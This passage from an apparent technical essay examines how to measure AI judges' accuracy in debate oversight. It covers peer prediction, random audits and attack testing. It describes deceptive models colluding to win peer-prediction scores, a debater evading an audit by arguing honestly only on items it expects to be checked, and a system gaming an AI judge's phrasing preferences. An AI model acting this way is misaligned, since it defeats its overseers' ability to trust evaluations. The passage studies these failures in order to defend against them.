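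In theory, if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium and no equilibrium gives a higher reward. When their beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately for large and varied groups. For a four-option question, if the two constants that measure variation in beliefs add up to 1, the bound requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep any gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments used far smaller groups and worked better than this bound suggests.

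In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the training never used the answer key.

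They also checked whether the scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. The pattern also held for the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained, even though it was not instructed to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that resistance to deception grows as the expert gets weaker relative to the participants. They suggest that an expert that can't solve a question relies more on the hint, so a misleading hint does more damage and scores worse. Their detailed results don't consistently follow this pattern. Across pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on between 44% and 81% of questions. The highest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter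 expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, and the lowest from an expert smaller than its participants.

Telling correct answers from incorrect ones was harder. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always low, but that doesn't account for a negative one. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

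The guarantee is also about honesty, not truth. A model that sincerely holds a common misconception will help the expert predict other models that share it, and will earn a good score. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found items on which all nine of its judges were wrong, so models that answer questions could easily share mistakes too.

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it, because the model has to discover by trial and error what is rewarded. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that agents using a broad family of reward-based learning methods converge to truth-telling under one such scheme, but the proof doesn't cover the scoring method that Qiu and colleagues used.

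Collusion is the main obstacle to using this method on debaters. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. When experimenters assign one side of a debate the wrong answer, half of the debaters argue for something false, which is the proportion at which deceptive answers began to score higher with Mistral-7B.

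## Which estimates hold whatever the debater does

Peer prediction and the crowdsourcing methods need some judges or models whose errors the debater doesn't control, and an evaluator may not be able to tell whether any exist. A random audit works without such judges or models. After the debater has argued and the judge has decided, the evaluator draws some items at random and asks experts for the right answers.

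### Why a random draw is enough

Suppose a model has given a million answers and a judge has accepted or rejected each one, so the judge's errors are already fixed. An evaluator then draws 400 of the answers at random, with the same chance for each. Averaged over all possible samples, the share of correct answers in the sample equals the share among all million answers. This holds even if the debater put every error on one wrong answer or led a whole panel into the same mistakes, because the randomness comes from the draw and the estimate requires no assumptions about the errors.

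The evaluator could stop there and ignore the judge, but a million verdicts contain useful information even if many are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Count an accepted answer as 1 and a rejected one as 0, and count the experts' labels the same way. Then

estimated accuracy = (mean verdict over all answers) + (mean of expert label minus verdict, over the audited answers)

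The first term is the judge's raw score, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error in the sample. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version for a fixed list of items. It requires the labelled items to be a uniformly random subset of the list, but assumes nothing about where the items came from.

In the earlier example, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones during calibration, and the model is right 60% of the time. Better arguments raise the judge's acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, so it now accepts 70% of all answers. In a typical sample of 400, the judge rejects 24 correct answers and accepts 64 wrong ones. The mean difference is (24 − 64) / 400 = −0.10, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

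| Wrong answers the judge accepts | All answers the judge accepts | Rogan–Gladen with the old rates | Audit estimate, on average | 95% margin with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 60% | 60% | ±3.7 points |
| 40% | 70% | 71% | 60% | ±4.5 points |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 60% | ±5.5 points |

The debater can't shift the audit estimate away from 60%, but it can make the estimate less precise. The 400 expert labels alone would give a margin of 4.8 points, so in the last row the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the verdicts.

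These margins come from a variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. When the list is very long, the variance of the estimate is about (d − b²) / m, where d is the share of answers on which judge and expert disagree, b is the gap between the judge's raw score and the true accuracy, and m is the number of audited answers. In the middle row, d is 0.22 and b is 0.10, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21 / 400), or 0.045.

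An evaluator can also give the judge less influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the verdicts by a weight in both terms of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, and the best weight never does worse than the expert labels alone. In the three rows above, the best weight would give margins of 3.4, 4.1 and 4.8 points. With that weight, a thoroughly deceived judge doesn't widen the margin, but barely narrows it.

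Good predictions can substantially reduce the number of human labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 with the help of an image classifier. In an analysis of health insurance, the reduction was much smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569.

### Labels from a different model

The guarantee no longer holds if the labelled and unlabelled items come from different populations. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to such cases, but each extension needs another assumption. One extension allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two populations but assumes that the predictor's confusion matrix stays the same, which is the fixed-error assumption again.

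Rogan–Gladen works even if the calibration set has the wrong mix of correct and incorrect answers, but it needs the judge's error rates to stay the same. An audit of a random sample works whatever those error rates are.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the first half of this trade. Their method uses calibration labels to estimate the average label for each judge score. When they changed the calibration set so that one option was correct in 30% of pairs, but left it at about 51% in the test set, their estimate was 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was within one point of the true value. When the two sets matched, their method was more precise, with a margin of error of 1.5 points compared with 13.5 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because it uses the judge's full score instead of a yes or no.

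*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from a small labelled set, then runs a statistical test that limits the false-alarm rate. The source of the labels matters more than the choice of formula. If the labelled set is a fresh random sample of the answers being scored, a method like this can be protected in the same way as the audit, because its TPR and FPR estimates are current.

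Collecting fresh labels for every new model is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan propose checking whether an old calibration still works. They calibrated a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 user prompts, using GPT-5's scores in place of expert labels. For each new model or system prompt, they tested whether the calibrated judge's scores differed on average from GPT-5's. The old calibration passed for the same model run again, a larger Llama model and a changed system prompt. It failed for a model told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model answered the same user prompts, so only the answers could have caused the failure.

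They recommend 50 to 200 labels per model for this check. That was more than enough to detect an error of 31 points, but a persuasive debater may cause a smaller one. Suppose the judge in the table was calibrated with their method, and its false-positive rate then rises from 20% to 40%. The calibrated score would overrate the model by about 6 points. An ordinary test at the 5% level would detect this 16% of the time with 50 labels and 49% of the time with 200. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and an evaluator learns more from the confidence interval for the average difference.

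Landesberg and Narayan also warn that errors in different parts of the data can cancel, so a judge can pass on average while overrating some kinds of answer. None of the models in their experiment had trained against the judge.

### How many labels an audit needs

For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, an evaluator who uses expert labels alone needs

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

labels. The 0.25 is the largest variance that a yes-or-no quantity can have, so 384 is enough whatever the true accuracy. The length of the list hardly matters. Precision is expensive, though, because halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,600.

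Rare errors are a harder problem. If 1% of items contain a certain error, an audit of 100 items will miss it with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. An audit needs 299 items for a 95% chance of including the error at least once, and about 30,000 items if the error occurs in only one out of 10,000. The estimate of average accuracy remains unbiased in these cases, but it offers little protection against a debater that wins honestly almost every time and deceives the judge on the few questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

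Evaluators can audit a larger share of the items where they expect more errors. They might audit half of the items on which a panel of judges was closely divided and 1% of the rest, then count each audited item from the first group twice and each from the second a hundred times. The estimate is still unbiased because the evaluators know every item's chance of selection. If most of the errors are in the second group instead, the estimate will be very noisy, because each error found there counts as a hundred.

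### What can spoil an audit

The mathematics accounts for the draw but not for mistakes by the experts, who could be misled by the same argument as the judge if they read the debate. They should therefore work without the transcript or the verdict, and ideally answer the question themselves before they see the model's answer.

Graders can be only partly blinded when the answer itself is persuasive. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment read no debate, yet they accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained because its programs had become harder to read. Experts can't grade a program without access to it, but they can run tests that the model has never seen.

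A more serious difficulty is that researchers want to use debate on questions that experts can't answer well without help. If experts need the debater's arguments to reach an answer, the evaluator must choose between unreliable blind labels and labels that the debater may have influenced. Auditing only the questions that experts can answer alone gives a sound estimate for those questions, but applying that estimate to harder questions requires assuming that the judge's error rates are the same on both.

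The debater also must not be able to predict the sample. If it misleads the judge on 20% of items but knows which 400 the experts will check, it can argue honestly on those, and the audit will find none of those errors. Drawing the sample after the arguments and verdicts are final prevents this.

Reusing an old sample brings the problem back, even if nobody intends to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revised itself to score higher with an AI judge. Its score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it had learned to copy phrasing the judge scored highly, without really improving. A judge later tuned on ten cases with known answers came to fit those cases instead of human judgment in general. Labels from one audit can improve the next version of a judge or a debater, but the evaluator then needs a new random sample to score it.

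Finally, the sample has to come from the policy being scored, because error rates can change quickly during training. In Wang's experiment, the smaller model raised the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge's false-positive rate from 45% to about 72% in roughly 19 training steps, or about 1,200 answers. An expert audit of an early version would have been out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

### A bound for experts who make mistakes

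An audit with imperfect experts gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge agrees with them. The agreement formula correctly converts this rate into the judge's accuracy only if the judge's and the experts' errors are independent. A debater can make those errors correlated enough that the formula gives 94.4% for a judge who is 85% accurate.

A weaker statement holds without independence. If the expert is right about an item, the judge is right exactly when the two agree. Being right and agreeing with the expert can therefore come apart only on items the expert got wrong. If a is the rate of agreement, e the expert's accuracy and j the judge's accuracy, then

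a − (1 − e) ≤ j ≤ a + (1 − e)

If the judge agrees with the expert on 90% of items and the expert is right on 95%, the judge's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if the judge shares all of the expert's mistakes, and 95% if the judge is right on every item the expert got wrong. The bound also holds with more than two possible answers. By the same reasoning, an audit's estimate of the model's own accuracy can be off by at most the experts' error rate.

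Sampling error widens the range further. If the 90% agreement rate comes from 384 audited items, it has a margin of 3 points, so the range becomes 82% to 98%. More labels would shrink that margin, but only better experts can reduce the 5 points on either side that come from expert error. Annotators on QuALITY's hard questions were 89% accurate, and a judge who agreed with such experts 90% of the time might be only 79% accurate.

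Experts' errors can distort both scores in a comparison between two judges. With experts who are 95% accurate, one judge could score 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low. The first judge's lead would have to exceed 10 points plus the margin for sampling error to prove that it is better.

The evaluator has to learn e from something other than the agreement data, because the same agreement rate fits many pairs of accuracies. Comparing experts with one another doesn't determine e either. If two experts disagree on 6% of items, at least one of them must be wrong on 3% or more, but experts who agree on everything could still share any number of mistakes.

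Outside evidence might come from questions that a later experiment or proof has settled, or from programs with a deliberately planted bug. Using it requires assuming that experts are as accurate on the audited items as on these cases, which is a weaker form of the fixed-error assumption. If a model has learned to give wrong answers of a kind that experts tend to miss, the experts' record on ordinary questions will overstate their accuracy on the audited items.

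The evaluator could reduce this problem with a second random draw, picking 100 of the 400 audited items for a much slower check by several specialists and using the result to estimate e for this particular list. With 100 items, an estimate of 95% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the specialists may share the first experts' misconceptions. But the debater would no longer gain anything from differences between the audited items and those used earlier to measure the experts.

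### Accuracy under attack

An audit covers only the arguments that the debater actually made. A developer may want to know how a judge would cope with a debater that tried much harder to deceive it. An evaluator can estimate this by taking questions with known answers and having several debaters try to win with wrong ones. The debaters might include a model trained against this judge, a model that writes many drafts and submits the most persuasive, and a person who has studied the judge's habits. The evaluator measures the judge's accuracy against each debater and reports the lowest.

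If three attackers get the judge to accept 20%, 30% and 55% of their wrong answers, the evaluator should report 55%. The 35% average would be misleading, because training can lead a debater to whichever method works best. The evaluator should also report how many correct answers the judge accepts, since a judge who rejects everything would resist every attack.

The highest success rate among several attacks tends to overstate how well that attack works when the samples are small. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 questions. The highest measured rate would average about 37% by chance alone. Retesting the winning attack on new questions removes this bias.

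Liu and colleagues' experiment on rhetoric shows how hard it is to report a worst case. That would require an estimate for the most effective of the four techniques instead of the average, but the study was too small to measure any single technique's effect precisely. The interval for anchoring, for example, ran from −2.4 to 20.4 points.

The search for attacks was also fairly weak. Liu and colleagues screened their rewrites on six language models and didn't look for the ones that worked best on people, which a debater trained on human verdicts would do.

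### Lie detectors and faked injuries

Psychologists have tested other human judgments this way for decades, by asking people to beat the test. In a common form of polygraph examination, the examiner compares a suspect's bodily reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to unrelated but uncomfortable control questions. Stronger reactions to the crime questions count as a sign of guilt, so a guilty person can pass by reacting more strongly to the control questions.

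In *Mental and physical countermeasures reduce the accuracy of polygraph tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) ran a mock crime experiment with 120 people, 100 of them guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty participants to bite their tongue, press their toes against the floor or count backwards by sevens during the control questions. About half of the trained participants beat the test, and the countermeasures were hard to detect. An error rate measured on guilty people who use no countermeasures would be a poor guide to how the test performs on people who have prepared for it.

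Researchers have tested whether clinicians can spot someone faking brain damage, perhaps to win compensation. In *Pediatric malingering* (1988), Faust, Hart and Guilmette told three children aged 9 to 12 to do badly on neuropsychological tests, with hardly any advice on how. Of 42 neuropsychologists who reviewed the results, 93% concluded that something was wrong with the child, and none detected the faking. The study shows that experts can fail completely against untrained opponents, though three children are far too few to estimate how often faking succeeds in general.

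One way to catch people faking memory loss is a test on which even someone with no memory should score about half. Out of 50 questions with two choices each, a person who guesses will get 18 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a much lower score suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. This works on fakers who don't understand the test. Someone who does can aim for 30 out of 50, so a detection rate measured on the first group wouldn't apply to them.

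Accuracy under attack has the same weakness. The highest error rate that any finite set of attackers causes is only a lower bound on the judge's worst error rate. The tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied hardly ever appeared in the base model's ordinary answers, so an attack test that used only those answers would probably have missed them.

The result therefore means little without a description of the attack, including which models attacked the judge, how many drafts they could try on each question, and whether they had trained against this judge or only against similar ones. Two judges can be compared fairly if they faced the same attackers with the same limits on drafts and training. A judge that resisted attackers with ten drafts per question may still fail against a debater trained against it for thousands of steps.
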